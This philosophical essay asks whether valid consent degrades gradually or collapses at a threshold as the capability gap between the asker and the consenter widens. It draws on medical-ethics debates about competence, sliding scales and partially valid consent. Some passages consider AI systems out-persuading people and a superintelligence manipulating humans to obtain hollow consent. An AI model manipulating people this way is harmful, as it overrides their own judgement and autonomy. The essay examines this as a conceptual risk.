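# Does Consent Weaken Gradually or Fail at a Threshold When One Party Is Far More Capable?

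## What makes consent valid, and how a gap in ability threatens it

Consent is the act by which a person permits someone else to do what would otherwise wrong them. Enoch illustrates this in *Flawed Consent* with the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd's line that consent turns "a trespass into a dinner party". Medicine, contract, sexual ethics and theories of legitimate government all rely on consent.

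Bajaj and Tomlin (2023), in *Consenting Under Coercion*, describe what they call the standard picture, on which consent removes a duty that one person owes another. In their example, Tom has a duty not to touch Ian's hair until Ian tells him that he may. Consent covers only the people and acts it was given for. To adapt an example from *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (Millum and Bromwich, 2018), a patient who lets her doctor draw blood has not allowed anyone else to put a needle in her arm, or allowed the doctor to hug her.

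Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, defines valid consent as consent that successfully releases someone from a duty. Saying yes does not always do this. In a case Dougherty modelled loosely on a 1958 Minnesota lawsuit, a patient signs a consent form for the removal of his prostate. His physician has not told him that the operation will make him sterile, and he is unwilling to become sterile. The physician wrongs him by operating despite the signed form, so his consent, unlike Ian's, is not valid.

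The physician in that case knew more than the patient, as physicians nearly always do. The capability gap is the difference in relevant ability between the party seeking consent and the party giving it. It includes persuasive asymmetry, a difference in the ability to change the other's mind, and predictive asymmetry, a difference in the ability to foresee how the other will respond. A salesman has a small advantage of both kinds over most customers, and an artificial system might one day have a much larger one over everyone.

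### The five conditions

*The Separate Grounds of Competence* (Bromwich and Millum, 2026) reports wide agreement that consent is valid if and only if it meets five conditions.

- Competence is the ability to make the decision in question. A toddler lacks it for almost everything, and most adults have it for most things.
- Disclosure is the asker's part: in medicine, telling the patient the nature and purpose of the treatment, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives.
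- Understanding means that the person consenting grasps what they are agreeing to.
- Voluntariness is freedom from control by others, with coercion as the plainest failure.
- The token is the outward sign of agreement, such as a signature, a nod or an arm held out for the needle.

Philosophers disagree about how much a person must understand to give valid consent. Some say the person must understand the purpose, risks, benefits and alternatives. Millum and Bromwich require only that the person knows they are giving consent, knows how to give or refuse it, and shares with the asker an understanding of what the asker will be allowed to do. If they are right, requiring understanding does little to protect the weaker party. Protection must then come mostly from disclosure and voluntariness, which depend on how the stronger party behaves.

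A capability gap threatens competence less than it threatens the other conditions. Competence is a trait of the person giving consent, and an adult who can weigh up an operation does not lose that ability because the person explaining it is unusually clever. An asker can still undermine competence directly, as in Dougherty's case of a physician who gives a patient a sedative that makes the patient less worried about risk and therefore willing to agree. A very capable asker might also propose things too complicated for the other party to assess at all.

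A gap in persuasive ability threatens voluntariness most. The usual tests of voluntariness look for threats, which a good enough persuader doesn't need. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a common distinction between manipulation, which works without the target's full awareness or understanding, and rational persuasion, which uses honest argument to bring people to beliefs they authentically endorse. It adds that researchers disagree about where to draw the line. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), on the ethics of social robots, argues that if hidden influence produced a decision, the decision was never the user's, and no amount of information makes it consent. As stated, this argument would rule out all consent, because every choice has causes that the chooser doesn't notice. It needs an account of which hidden causes take a decision away from a person. Such an account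 already matters in practice, since *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI is more persuasive than skilled people.

Predictive asymmetry undermines consent mainly through disclosure. Millum and Bromwich imagine a cancer patient, Miguel, whose oncologist invites him to join a trial of an experimental injection. In one version, she knows of three risks and mentions only two. They argue that Miguel's consent is invalid because she takes illegitimate control of his decision by withholding a fact she has reason to think he would find relevant. In another version, she discloses every risk she knows of but doesn't mention that the lead investigator has a bushy beard. Miguel is terrified of beards and would have refused if he had known. They consider his consent valid in this case because she had no reason to think the beard mattered to him and so could not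 use it to steer his decision.

If the oncologist could accurately predict Miguel's reactions, she would know about the beard, and her silence would become a means of control. Millum and Bromwich have ordinary doctors in mind and do not draw this conclusion, but their account seems to imply that the better an asker can predict someone's reactions, the more the asker has to disclose and the fewer omissions are innocent. An asker who could foresee the effect of each fact would find it hard to say anything without choosing the outcome.

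The two asymmetries will often occur together. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) forecasts that conversational agents will read a user's feelings from words, tone of voice and facial expression, and that developers will train them in sales tactics, negotiation and the known biases of human judgement. Reading feelings would improve an agent's predictions about the user, and the training would make it more persuasive. These forecasts concern likely products and do not measure how large either advantage will be.

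Being sure that someone will say yes does not supply the token of consent. In another of Millum and Bromwich's cases, someone asks to borrow a car, is told that the owner will think about it, correctly predicts that the owner will agree, and takes the car. The owner is reasonably outraged. Prediction still makes the token easier to obtain, because someone who knows when and how to ask will seldom be refused.

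It is also unclear whether the gap itself invalidates consent or only the stronger party's use of it does. Renzo (2022) complains that the philosophical debate has focused too much on the person consenting. Dougherty's account, by contrast, gives askers duties to put the other person in a good enough position to choose. If the person said yes because the asker breached such a duty, the asker cannot appeal to that yes as a justification. This principle covers the undisclosed sterility, the sedative, and threats. It also suggests that an asker who breached no duty might obtain valid consent however wide the gap.

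But Dougherty adds that consent also fails when the giver is not in a good enough position to decide, and that reaching such a position may take more help than the asker can offer. Under this condition, a wide enough gap in ability could defeat consent even when nobody is at fault.

### Autonomy, validity and permissibility

Discussions of consent often conflate how autonomous a choice was, whether the consent was valid, and whether the act was permissible all things considered. Answering one of these questions does not settle the other two.

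Autonomy is self-government, acting freely on a plan of one's own. Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in *Informed Consent*, point out that a minor may authorise a treatment autonomously and responsibly while the law treats the consent as invalid. Conversely, suppose the oncologist discloses everything to Miguel patiently and clearly, and he agrees while still believing that the injection must be safe because a doctor is offering it. His choice is a poor example of autonomy, but on Millum and Bromwich's minimal account his consent can still be valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* leaves open whether even a competent decision is autonomous, partly because philosophical theories of autonomy set a standard that many ordinary decisions would not meet.

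A refusal can still be binding when it rests on a mistake that might invalidate consent. Suppose a patient refuses a safe and useful operation because of a simple factual mistake, and there is no time to correct it. The refusal is uninformed and so hardly autonomous, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that medical practice still forbids strapping the patient down and operating.

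Valid consent does not settle whether an act is permissible. Suppose Ian consents to Tom touching his hair, but Tom knows that this will bring disaster on a third person, Simon. Tom must not do it, although he would not wrong Ian. Valid consent is also not always necessary, since surgeons may save an unconscious patient. Sometimes even invalid consent can make an act permissible. If a neighbour mishears a request for her lawn blower as a request for her lawn mower and says yes, the borrower who innocently takes the blower does nothing wrong. The validity of her consent still matters. If he had asked to keep the blower and she had misheard in the same way, she would have grounds to ask for it back because her consent was invalid.

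Evidence that a powerful persuader shaped someone's choice is therefore evidence about that person's autonomy. But we need a further premise to conclude that the consent was invalid, and another to conclude that acting on it was wrong.

### Four possible curves

Let *g* be the size of the capability gap and *V(g)* the validity of consent given across it, from 1 (fully valid) to 0 (void). The dispute is over whether *V* declines gradually as *g* grows or drops to 0 at a threshold.

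The validity of consent might decline steadily as the gap in ability grows, without collapsing at any point. This fits most naturally with a graded view, on which validity comes in degrees. Bajaj and Tomlin defend partially valid consent, which weakens a duty without removing it. They developed the idea for people whom a third party coerces into dealing with someone else, and they accept that consent given to the coercer is simply invalid. Extending the idea to differences in ability needs its own defence.

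*V(g)* might be a single step, equal to 1 up to some gap *g\** and 0 beyond it. This is the threshold view, on which consent is fully valid above some level of ability, information and freedom, and invalid below it. It fits the standard picture, in which consent is either valid or invalid.

The threshold *g\** might also shrink as the possible harm grows. A gap in ability that doesn't invalidate agreement to a film recommendation could then invalidate agreement to surgery. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock proposed such a sliding scale for competence, with a higher standard for riskier choices. Bromwich and Millum object that risk does not make a decision harder to make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on informed consent suggests that the voluntariness required may also vary with the type of intervention, in which case the same idea could apply to persuasion.

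Finally, *V* might stay near 1 over a long plateau and then drop. People learn some resistance to manipulation by growing up among salesmen, flatterers and advertisers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) grants that humans have some defences against manipulation by other humans, but holds that a superintelligence could plausibly discover strategies quite unlike those people are prepared for. If so, differences in ability within the human range would matter little to consent, and experience with them would give little warning of what happens beyond that range. This is conjecture, and the argument does not establish where people's defences would fail or that they would all fail together.

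### Where a threshold could sit

On a graph, the plateau followed by a drop looks much like the single step, but the two differ in what causes the fall. Separating the validity of consent from the quality of the underlying choice helps explain this difference. Let *q(g)* be how well informed and how free a choice is when the gap in ability is *g*.

A threshold in human psychology would be a sudden fall in *q* itself. People would cope with persuasion up to a certain level of skill, and beyond that level their judgement would no longer affect what they agreed to. Experiments are needed to establish whether such a level exists and where it lies.

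The moral concept of consent can have a threshold even if *q* declines smoothly, because a person either has waived a right or has not, and validity requires some minimum of *q*. No experiment can find that minimum, since measuring how free a choice was does not settle how free it had to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns against treating the need for informed consent as fundamentally "a single constraint or threshold". This counts against a single threshold for all consent, but still allows several, one for each condition or each kind of decision.

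A threshold may also come from a rule that people adopt for practical reasons. Beauchamp and Faden distinguish autonomous authorisation from approval that is merely effective under an institution's rules, and an age of majority belongs to the second category. It is a bright-line rule, one that applies whenever a simple fact holds, without inquiry into the particular case. People can support such a rule without believing that judgement arrives overnight at that age. They can justify it by the difficulty of assessing each person and the consequences of mistakes, even if both psychological capacity and the moral concept of consent vary by degree.

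A wide gap in ability is also one reason to require consent. The encyclopedia entry describes a rationale based on non-domination, the idea that nobody should be under another's arbitrary control. On that rationale, consent matters most where the difference in knowledge is greatest. With systems more capable than any human, a wider gap increases both the need for consent and the doubt about whether it is valid.

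Suppose such a system works under a consent constraint, which requires it to act on people or their interests only with their valid consent. If its skill at persuasion and prediction invalidates any agreement it obtains, the constraint blocks every action it covers, however beneficial. If the agreement still counts as valid, the system can obtain it almost at will, and the constraint becomes a formality. It can then be satisfied by hollow consent, which is approval that meets the formal requirement but is given with little or no judgement.

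## From degrees of ability to a yes-or-no permission

People's ability to make decisions varies by degrees, but a surgeon who asks for consent needs a yes or a no. The threshold view is the usual way of turning a degree of ability into a yes-or-no answer. Philosophers have developed it mostly for competence, and mostly for patients whose illness casts doubt on their ability to decide. Their arguments also bear on healthy adults who deal with a much more capable party.

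### The standard view and the reasons for it

Den Hartogh (2015), in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, lists the abilities that most writers include in competence. A competent person can tell the options apart, understand their main consequences, allow roughly for how likely these are, judge them by her own values, and decide accordingly. People have these abilities in different degrees, so we could in principle place a person's competence on a scale, but doctors and lawyers usually want to know whether she has enough of them. Den Hartogh thinks that many writers confuse these two senses of "competence". How much ability someone has is a factual question, but whether it is enough for others to let her decision stand, even a bad one, is a moral question.

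Requiring perfect understanding would disqualify nearly everyone, so Faden and Beauchamp ask for substantial rather than full autonomy. The four-abilities model is the widely accepted standard in American medicine. As Bromwich and Millum describe it, a patient is competent if she can communicate a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate her own situation and what each option would mean for her, and reason about the options. Clinicians assess these abilities with instruments such as the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T).

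The assessment separates competent patients, whose consent doctors must seek, from those for whom somebody else decides. Among competent patients, more ability brings no more authority. A professor of oncology has the same right to refuse chemotherapy as a patient who only just passes the assessment. Competence does depend on the task, which den Hartogh says health professionals often overlook. Someone may be able to decide about her diet but not about managing her estate.

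The main argument for this arrangement comes from the nature of authority. If we accept a doctor's authority about a drug, we believe her whether she says that it has a certain side effect or that it doesn't. If a government has authority over the roads, drivers keep to whichever side it picks. Den Hartogh calls this content-independence. A patient's right to decide must likewise cover her mistakes, because she needs no authority to get her way when everyone already agrees with her. So a doctor can't set aside a competent patient's refusal merely by showing that it is unwise.

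Equality is another reason to make permission yes-or-no. Doctors presume that patients are competent unless they have reason to doubt it. They could hardly test everyone, but den Hartogh argues that, more fundamentally, people can treat each other as moral equals only if they presume competence. If authority kept rising with ability, a brilliant patient would have a stronger right to refuse surgery than an average one. In practice, though, doctors often test the competence of patients who refuse a proposed treatment and seldom test those who accept it. Some critics call this paternalism, meaning interference with people for their own good. Den Hartogh replies that testing every patient would be far more paternalistic.

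Other people also need to know whether someone's consent is valid. A surgeon has to decide whether to operate, and someone who buys a second-hand bracelet has to know whether she now owns it. Bromwich and Millum reject the usual accounts of competence but keep a threshold, because capacity assessments must settle such practical questions.

### Whether the cut-off is arbitrary

If the pass mark on a competence test is 50 out of 100, a patient who scores 51 may refuse an operation but a patient who scores 49 may not. It is hard to see what could justify that difference.

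Timmer (2021), in *Thresholds in Distributive Justice*, answers a similar objection to thresholds for goods such as income and health care. His answers apply to consent only by analogy. He argues that the reason for a threshold sometimes also fixes its level. If justice requires only that people be well nourished, the threshold is the point at which they have enough food, and more food makes no difference to justice. An equivalent for consent would be a level of ability above which more ability gives no further reason to defer to a person's decision. Such a level is harder to find, because better reasoning usually reduces mistakes however able a person already is.

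Timmer also argues that we often need only a range for the threshold. After the December 2004 tsunami, nobody needed an exact poverty line to see that many survivors lacked food and housing. Similarly, a toddler and an alert adult clearly fall on different sides of any sensible line for competence. For doubtful cases, Timmer suggests assigning a burden of proof or leaving the matter to someone's discretion. The presumption of competence already places the burden on whoever doubts the patient's competence.

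This is a good defence of having a threshold somewhere, but it is less convincing for the patient who scores 49. She loses the whole right to decide over a difference that might come from a bad night's sleep, so a vague line harms the patients closest to it.

### The sliding scale

A single pass mark also gives strange results when decisions differ in importance. Bromwich and Millum imagine Medhi, who has moderate dementia and leukaemia. He can't grasp that a drug trial is mainly meant to find out what an experimental drug does to the body, and he remains convinced that it will cure him. It seems right that he shouldn't decide alone whether to join. But Medhi has also given blood for years and knows what that involves. When a nurse offers plasma donation as an alternative, he can't remember the difference long enough to compare the two, and he just wants to give blood. Under the four-abilities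 model, he would be incompetent to make that choice. The model would also rule out most decisions by an eight-year-old, who can surely agree to a hug or buy a toy. Lowering the pass mark far enough to let Medhi give blood would also let him join the trial.

Buchanan and Brock's sliding scale avoids this by requiring more ability for riskier decisions. "No single standard for competence is adequate for all decisions," they write.

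In an invented example, the ability score required to make a decision is 30 + 60*r*, where *r* is the decision's risk from 0 to 1. Rosa scores 60 out of 100. Having a harmless mole removed carries a risk of 0.1, so she needs 36 and may decide for herself. Refusing an operation for acute appendicitis carries a risk of 0.9, so she needs 84 and may not make that decision, although her abilities are the same.

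Bromwich and Millum object that the sliding scale has little to do with ability. A juggler who can manage three balls may drop them when she tries four, and whether the balls are dangerous makes no difference. Similarly, decisions are hard when the considerations are complex, and riskier decisions aren't necessarily more complex. Bromwich and Millum describe a young woman with a mild cognitive impairment and acute appendicitis. She understands that the operation will probably save her life, and wants it for that reason. She doesn't understand the choice about an additional X-ray, which means weighing a small chance of catching a wrong diagnosis against a tiny long-term cancer risk and a fee. On a sliding scale she could be competent to decide about the X-ray but not the operation, even though the operation is the choice she understands.

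Their objection succeeds if the pass mark is supposed to measure a person's ability. It is weaker if the pass mark sets how much ability a person needs before others should defer to her. Risk is clearly relevant to that decision, just as it is when we lend a car more cautiously than a bicycle. Den Hartogh reads the sliding scale the second way, and his reading also matters for the best-known argument against the scale.

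### Wicclair's symmetry argument

The philosopher Mark Wicclair pointed out that on a sliding scale a patient may be competent to accept a proposal but not to refuse it. Suppose Rosa scores 60. Accepting the appendix operation carries a low risk, say 0.1, and requires a score of 36, but refusing it requires 84. Buchanan and Brock accept this result. Wicclair thinks it makes no sense, and Bromwich and Millum agree, because if only one of Rosa's two answers counts, it is hard to see how she has the ability, or the right, to decide.

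Den Hartogh first defends the asymmetry as it applies to ability alone. If we ask someone to do a sum and he gets it right, we reasonably conclude that he can do it, and if he gets it wrong, we begin to doubt it. Choices can be evidence of ability in the same way. But a pass mark is meant to settle who has authority, and den Hartogh agrees with Wicclair that authority can't depend on which answer a person gives.

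If Rosa lacks the authority to refuse the operation, she also lacks the authority to accept it, so even if she refuses and then changes her mind, her doctors still need the consent of a legal representative. This is easy to miss in practice, because doctors presume that patients are competent and seldom test those who agree at once.

It doesn't follow that the required ability must be the same for every choice. Den Hartogh repairs the sliding scale by attaching the risk to the choice as a whole. Since one of Rosa's options has a risk of 0.9, she needs an ability of 84 to make the choice, whichever option she prefers. Her authority may also depend on which options are available. A person may have the right to choose among A, B and C, although A is clearly best for her, but lack the right to choose when a much more harmful D is added. Rosa might therefore have the authority to pick between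 two surgical techniques but not to decide whether to have surgery. This version of the sliding scale avoids Wicclair's objection, but it also invalidates consent that nobody wanted to question.

Other writers try to keep the sliding scale by treating it as a rule about evidence. As the stakes rise, Buchanan and Brock themselves ask for both more ability and greater "certainty that the standard is satisfied". A defender could keep only the demand for certainty. *Capacity, autonomy, and risk* defends such a "quality of evidence" view, and *Justifying risk-related standards of capacity via autonomy alone* (2021) derives risk-related standards from a reasonable-person standard and the assumption that patients have capacity. Suppose that the true pass mark is always 50 and that Rosa's score of 60 could be wrong by 15 points either way. That may be good enough evidence for removing a mole but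 not for letting her die of appendicitis. Rosa either has the capacity to make the choice or lacks it, and only the doctors' confidence varies. This seems the simplest account of why doctors look harder at dangerous refusals, but it can't by itself justify overruling Rosa once they are sure that she passes.

Navin, Brummett and Wasserman (2021) challenge the symmetry between consent and refusal from the other direction. In *Three Kinds of Decision-Making Capacity for Refusing Medical Interventions*, they argue that some patients who fall below the standard threshold still have the authority to refuse treatment. One difference between consent and refusal could support this view. Valid consent gives someone else a new permission to touch, cut or inject, whereas a refusal leaves everyone's duties unchanged.

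### Den Hartogh's case for dropping the threshold

Den Hartogh ultimately wants to abandon the yes-or-no concept of competence. He starts from a distinction between soft paternalism, which overrides people who are not competent, and hard paternalism, which overrides people who are. The orthodox position is that soft paternalism is sometimes justified and hard paternalism never is. Supporters of the sliding scale seem to agree, but they have already counted the danger of Rosa's refusal in deciding that she isn't competent. This leaves hard paternalists no further reason to overrule her, so the ban on hard paternalism is true by definition. Other writers keep a fixed standard of competence but allow doctors to override a competent person when the harm is great enough. Den Hartogh thinks the two views differ only in wording, since both let ability and risk together settle whether the decision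 stands.

He finds only one real alternative, which he attributes to John Stuart Mill and the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. On this one-dimensional view, ability alone gives people authority, and once they have enough ability, no risk to themselves can remove that authority. It is hard to say how much ability is enough. If what matters is that people govern their own lives, being able to tell options apart and choose between them should be enough. Nearly all the patients whom doctors now classify as incompetent can do that.

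Feinberg answered that soft paternalism serves a person's real wishes. In Mill's example, a man is about to step onto a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe. We may stop him because he doesn't want to fall, and he will thank us afterwards. Den Hartogh replies that most cases aren't like this. Carers may have good reasons for not letting a woman with dementia cook her own meals or spend her own money, but she won't thank them when they explain, and they can't justify the restrictions *to her*.

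A defender of the one-dimensional view could instead define autonomy as shaping one's life around fairly stable values. Ability would then matter because people with very poor judgement can't reliably carry out their own plans. But some decisions affect the overall shape of a life more than others, and some fit a person's lasting values badly, as may happen during a depressive episode. If those differences matter too, the theory again has more than one dimension.

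Den Hartogh would ask directly whether to respect a particular decision, weighing the person's abilities, the risk of harm, how central the matter is to her sense of herself, and how invasive it would be to overrule her. Making people wear moped helmets, for example, is much less invasive than locking them in an institution. He also thinks a patient with Alzheimer's disease can retain enough authority that others should let her make certain mistakes that harm her.

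Den Hartogh's criticism of the sliding scale is convincing, since a doctor who says "not competent" when she means "too dangerous" presents a value judgement as a medical finding. His alternative, open weighing, is riskier. He himself says that our fallibility about other people's real interests is the strongest argument for the one-dimensional view, at least in law. A threshold stops a confident person from reconsidering whether to respect a choice every time he disagrees with it, and open weighing removes that protection. Open weighing also still ends in a yes-or-no permission, because the doctor has to either respect the refusal or override it.

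### Two rights with two thresholds

A competent adult can release others from duties by consenting, and she can demand that they not interfere with her decisions for her own good. Most writers assume that the same abilities give her both rights. Bromwich and Millum think that the whole dispute rests on this assumption and that nobody has defended it. They argue that the power to consent requires much less ability than the right against interference.

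Bromwich and Millum argue that the power to consent matters because it lets people direct their lives by what they value, so it requires the capacity to value. Following the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, they take valuing something to include believing that it is worthwhile, tending to feel emotions about it that seem fitting, and treating it as a source of reasons. A toddler who wants to bang a drum doesn't yet value anything in this sense, but someone with fairly advanced dementia often still does. Bromwich and Millum's main example is Donna Rayhons, an American woman with severe Alzheimer's disease. Prosecutors charged her husband Henry with sexual abuse after her nursing home's doctor concluded that she could no longer consent, but a court acquitted him. According to newspaper accounts, she was always pleased to see him and sometimes initiated intimacy. They argue that she may have been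 able to consent if she still valued her marriage.

The claim against paternalism requires more than the capacity to value. That capacity matters for the sake of a person's well-being, and a paternalist who cares about her well-being has already taken the value of choosing into account. A person can exclude harms to herself from the paternalist's calculation only by taking responsibility for them. To do that, she must be able to understand the relevant facts or the implications of not knowing them, see how they apply to her, reason from her values, and decide accordingly. Donna probably couldn't do this. On this account, her carers could therefore step in if sex left her distressed, even though her consent could be valid.

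Medhi can consent both to giving blood and to joining the trial. Nobody has a good reason to stop him from giving blood, but others may intervene in the trial because it is dangerous and he can't take responsibility for the risk. An eight-year-old can buy a toy for $10.99. If the same child offers $8,000 of his own savings for a gaming system, the shopkeeper shouldn't sell it to him, because she would take unfair advantage of him even though she wouldn't violate his rights. In England and Wales, a mature fourteen-year-old can consent to treatment that is in her interests, but doctors may override her if she refuses a life-saving appendectomy. On the sliding-scale view, this is because she is competent to accept treatment but not to refuse it. Bromwich and Millum say that she validly exercises the same power whether she accepts or refuses, but lacks the separate right that would stop others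 from overruling the dangerous choice.

The account provides a reply to the charge of arbitrariness, which den Hartogh's opponents lack. It places the threshold for consent at the lowest level of ability at which a person can benefit from directing her own life. Above that threshold, permission remains all-or-nothing, but the more she can benefit from choosing, the stronger the case for interference must be.

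The drawback is that valid consent does less for the person who gives it. A carer can accept that Medhi has validly agreed to the trial and still prevent him from joining. Bromwich and Millum answer that consent also lets people obtain things they want from others, such as a haircut or an operation. They add that even a person without the full claim keeps some protection, because anyone who interferes needs a reason strong enough to outweigh the value to her of choosing. That is a fair reply for Medhi and Donna, whose carers are on their side, but it is less reassuring for people whose protector also wants something from them.

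### What people require of valid consent

Philosophers who say that consent must be autonomous could mean that the person must be able to decide autonomously, or that the person must do so on this occasion. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, tested which of these ordinary people require. In three experiments, online participants read about someone who says yes. In one version, he can weigh the decision by his own values and does so. In another, he has the same ability but says yes without thinking. In the last, he lacks the ability. Participants then rated statements such as "Marvin's 'yes' didn't count as consent". The table gives the average ratings of valid consent on a scale from 1 to 7.

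| Experiment | Has the ability and uses it | Has the ability, doesn't use it | Lacks the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Surgery, sex or a police search (364 people) | 5.98 | 6.38 | 4.78 |
| 2. Surgery (384 people) | 6.15 | 5.93 | 5.21 |
| 3. Sale of a bracelet (153 people) | 5.84 | 4.80 | 2.75 |

In the first experiment, participants rated thoughtless consent slightly higher than careful consent. They noticed the thoughtlessness and were less inclined to agree that the thoughtless person had made the right choice (4.19 against 5.05), but they didn't think it made his consent less valid.

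The second experiment used more specific failures. Marvin agrees to ankle surgery on impulse, under peer pressure, out of superstition, or without the information he needs, and the story states that surgery is wrong for him. The difference between 6.15 and 5.93 was not statistically significant, though Demaree-Cotton and Sommers describe the evidence for no difference as weak. The uninformed Marvin seemed to do somewhat worse than the others, perhaps because people are familiar with informed consent in medicine, or perhaps by chance.

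The third experiment examined the consequences of consent. Jessica, recovering in hospital, lets Sam sell her precious diamond bracelet. Sam only wants the money and suspects that Jessica will regret the sale, but the buyer, Melanie, knows nothing of this. When Jessica had thought carefully, 81 per cent of participants said that Melanie now owned the bracelet, compared with 57 per cent when Jessica could have thought but didn't, and 21 per cent when heavy medication prevented her from thinking. When Jessica agreed without thinking although she could have, participants mostly thought it wrong of Sam to sell the bracelet, but most still said that Melanie owned it.

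Here, failing to use the ability did lower the ratings of consent. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers suspect that participants didn't fully believe that a woman just out of surgery was thinking clearly, and participants' ratings of her abilities support this. They also suggest that people may look more closely at how someone decided when the person asking appears to be exploiting them. The results call for some caution because about half of those recruited for the third experiment were excluded for failing attention checks or writing gibberish.

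On the whole, the results suggest that people's judgments of whether consent is valid depend more on having the capacity than on exercising it. They don't show whether people think of validity as all-or-nothing. An average of 4.78 could come from participants who all think the consent partly valid, from participants who are unsure, or from a mixture of firm yeses and firm noes. Popular opinion can't settle what consent morally requires, but it is evidence of what people are likely to accept as binding. In earlier work, Sommers found that participants tended to count even deceived people as having consented.

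### Where a capability gap enters

Timmer distinguishes absolute thresholds from relative ones. The number of calories a person needs to stay alive is absolute, since it doesn't depend on what others eat. A poverty line set at some fraction of the average income is relative, since it moves when other people get richer. Competence, as doctors assess it, is absolute because none of the four abilities is defined by comparison with the doctor's. The gap between doctor and patient therefore doesn't by itself affect whether the patient is competent.

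The gap could still lower a person's ability to make a decision. Rosa's 60 is what she can do with a clear explanation and time to think. Suppose each unit of the gap *g* takes *k* points off her performance. She then drops below the required score when *g* exceeds (60 − required score)/*k*. That limit is 24/*k* for the mole and 12/*k* for a decision with a risk of 0.3, where she needs 48. A steady loss of ability produces a sudden loss of permission, which happens at a smaller gap when the stakes are higher. Nobody has measured *k*, and there is no particular reason to expect the loss of ability to be linear.

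Whether this counts as a loss of competence depends on what the stronger party has done. A sedative takes away the ability to weigh a decision, while a charming, well-timed request leaves that ability intact but makes the person less likely to use it. The participants in Demaree-Cotton and Sommers's experiments would probably treat agreement to such a request as valid consent. But the experiments set aside interference by other people by design, and even the peer pressure in the second experiment didn't come from the doctor who was asking. The police search did involve askers with obvious power, and it received lower consent ratings overall. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers mention that power as one possible reason, alongside disapproval of the search.

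The capability gap might instead raise the level of competence that consent requires. On any sliding scale, where riskier choices require more competence, it does so indirectly if more capable parties propose riskier things. It would do so directly if competence were relative to the other party. Den Hartogh considers a rule that gives a person authority once we have more reason to trust her judgement of her interests than our own. A patient can often reach that point with a doctor, but no one could reach it with a system that always predicted people's interests better than they could. Den Hartogh rejects the rule for ordinary cases because governing oneself has value apart from the quality of the results, and that reason holds equally well when the other party is much more capable.

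On Bromwich and Millum's account, no difference in skill can take away the weaker party's power to consent as long as she still values things and understands what she is permitting. Her claim against paternalism is less secure. A proposal too complicated for any human to assess might put healthy adults in roughly the position Medhi was in with the trial. Their one advantage over him would be that they could know they didn't understand and take responsibility for going ahead anyway.

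Bromwich and Millum deal with unequal parties through conditions other than competence. They explain the wrong of sex between an adult and a child by grooming, coercion and harmful exploitation, so they don't need to claim that every child lacks competence. Treating a capability gap the same way would benefit the weaker party. If the gap made her incompetent, then by den Hartogh's symmetry she would lose the authority to refuse as well as to accept, and someone else would have to decide for her. If the gap only makes her agreement less voluntary, her consent may be invalid, but her refusal is still binding.

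## Consent that is only partly valid

On the graded view, a yes that someone gives under pressure or in partial ignorance can count for something without counting fully.

Enoch (2024), in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, uses boxing to show that consent can make an act less wrong without making it permissible. Suppose boxing is so harmful that it is wrong even when both boxers consent. Punching an opponent is still much less wrong than punching a stranger without warning, because the opponent consented.

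Enoch also gives a practical reason for taking flawed consent seriously. People seldom deal with each other under perfectly just conditions, so if every background injustice voided consent, hardly any consent would be valid. Differences in ability raise the same worry, since most doctors, lenders and sellers know more than the people they deal with. A graded view can treat such consent as flawed but still partly valid.

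### Two accounts of partial validity

Dougherty's Ameliorative View holds that partially valid consent leaves an act wrong but makes the wrong less grave. Fully valid consent removes the wrong, and fully invalid consent changes nothing. Dougherty introduced the idea to account for cases of minor coercion. Suppose a man tells his flatmate that he will sulk all week and hide her headphones unless she lends him her bicycle, and she gives in. He wrongs her by taking the bicycle, but less seriously than if she had refused and he had taken it anyway.

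Bajaj and Tomlin extend the idea to consent given under severe threats from a third party. Their central cases concern a woman who agrees to sex with one man because another has threatened to kill her. They reason that if flawed consent makes a wrong less grave, it should also weaken the duty not to commit that wrong. Considerations that could not have outweighed the duty at full strength may then outweigh it.

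Nadia has an old pear tree in her garden. An extortionist threatens her that he will burn down her shed unless her neighbour Omar cuts down the tree. Omar knows about the threat and can't stop it. Nadia tells Omar to go ahead.

Suppose Omar's duty to leave the tree alone has a strength of 10, and Nadia's consent under threat reduces it to 4. Saving the shed is worth 6 to her, which is more than 4, so Omar may cut down the tree. If she had refused, the duty would have stayed at 10 and the benefit of 6 would have been too small. Her consent therefore makes the act permissible without removing the duty. Omar is right to act, but he still wrongs her by breaching what is left of the duty.

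| What happens | Strength of the duty | Benefit of felling the tree | May Omar fell it? | Would felling it wrong Nadia? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia refuses | 10 | 6 | No | Yes |
| She agrees because the extortionist wants the tree felled | 4 | 6 | Yes | Yes, less seriously |
| She agrees because the extortionist only wants her to say yes | 4 | 0 | No | Yes, less seriously |
| She agrees freely | 0 | Any | Yes | No |

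In the third row, Nadia's words alone save the shed, so felling the tree achieves nothing and even the weakened duty forbids it. If the extortionist wanted to fell the tree himself, Bajaj and Tomlin would give her consent no weight, and his duty would stay at 10.

More generally, consent of validity *V* reduces a duty of strength *D* to *D*(1 − *V*), and the act is permissible only if its benefit *B* is greater than this remaining strength. Nadia's consent has a validity of 0.6. The numbers are invented, and Bajaj and Tomlin don't propose a way to measure validity, strength or benefit.

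### Whether Omar wrongs Nadia

Dougherty uses partial validity to compare how serious different wrongs are, but explains third-party threats differently. In a case from *Why does duress undermine consent?* (Dougherty 2019), a bully threatens to smash Victim's vase unless a bystander smashes her teapot, and Victim asks the bystander to smash the teapot. On Dougherty's account, her sincere request makes the bystander her agent in circumstances he can't control, so her consent is fully valid and he doesn't wrong her.

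Bajaj and Tomlin object that consent doesn't normally require a wish for the act. If Joan asks whether she may come in and Andrew coldly replies "If you must", she may come in, although he would rather she didn't. They think Dougherty confuses a reason to do something with permission to do it, both of which a request supplies. On their account, the permission in the teapot case is only partial, and Victim's wish gives the bystander the further reason he needs.

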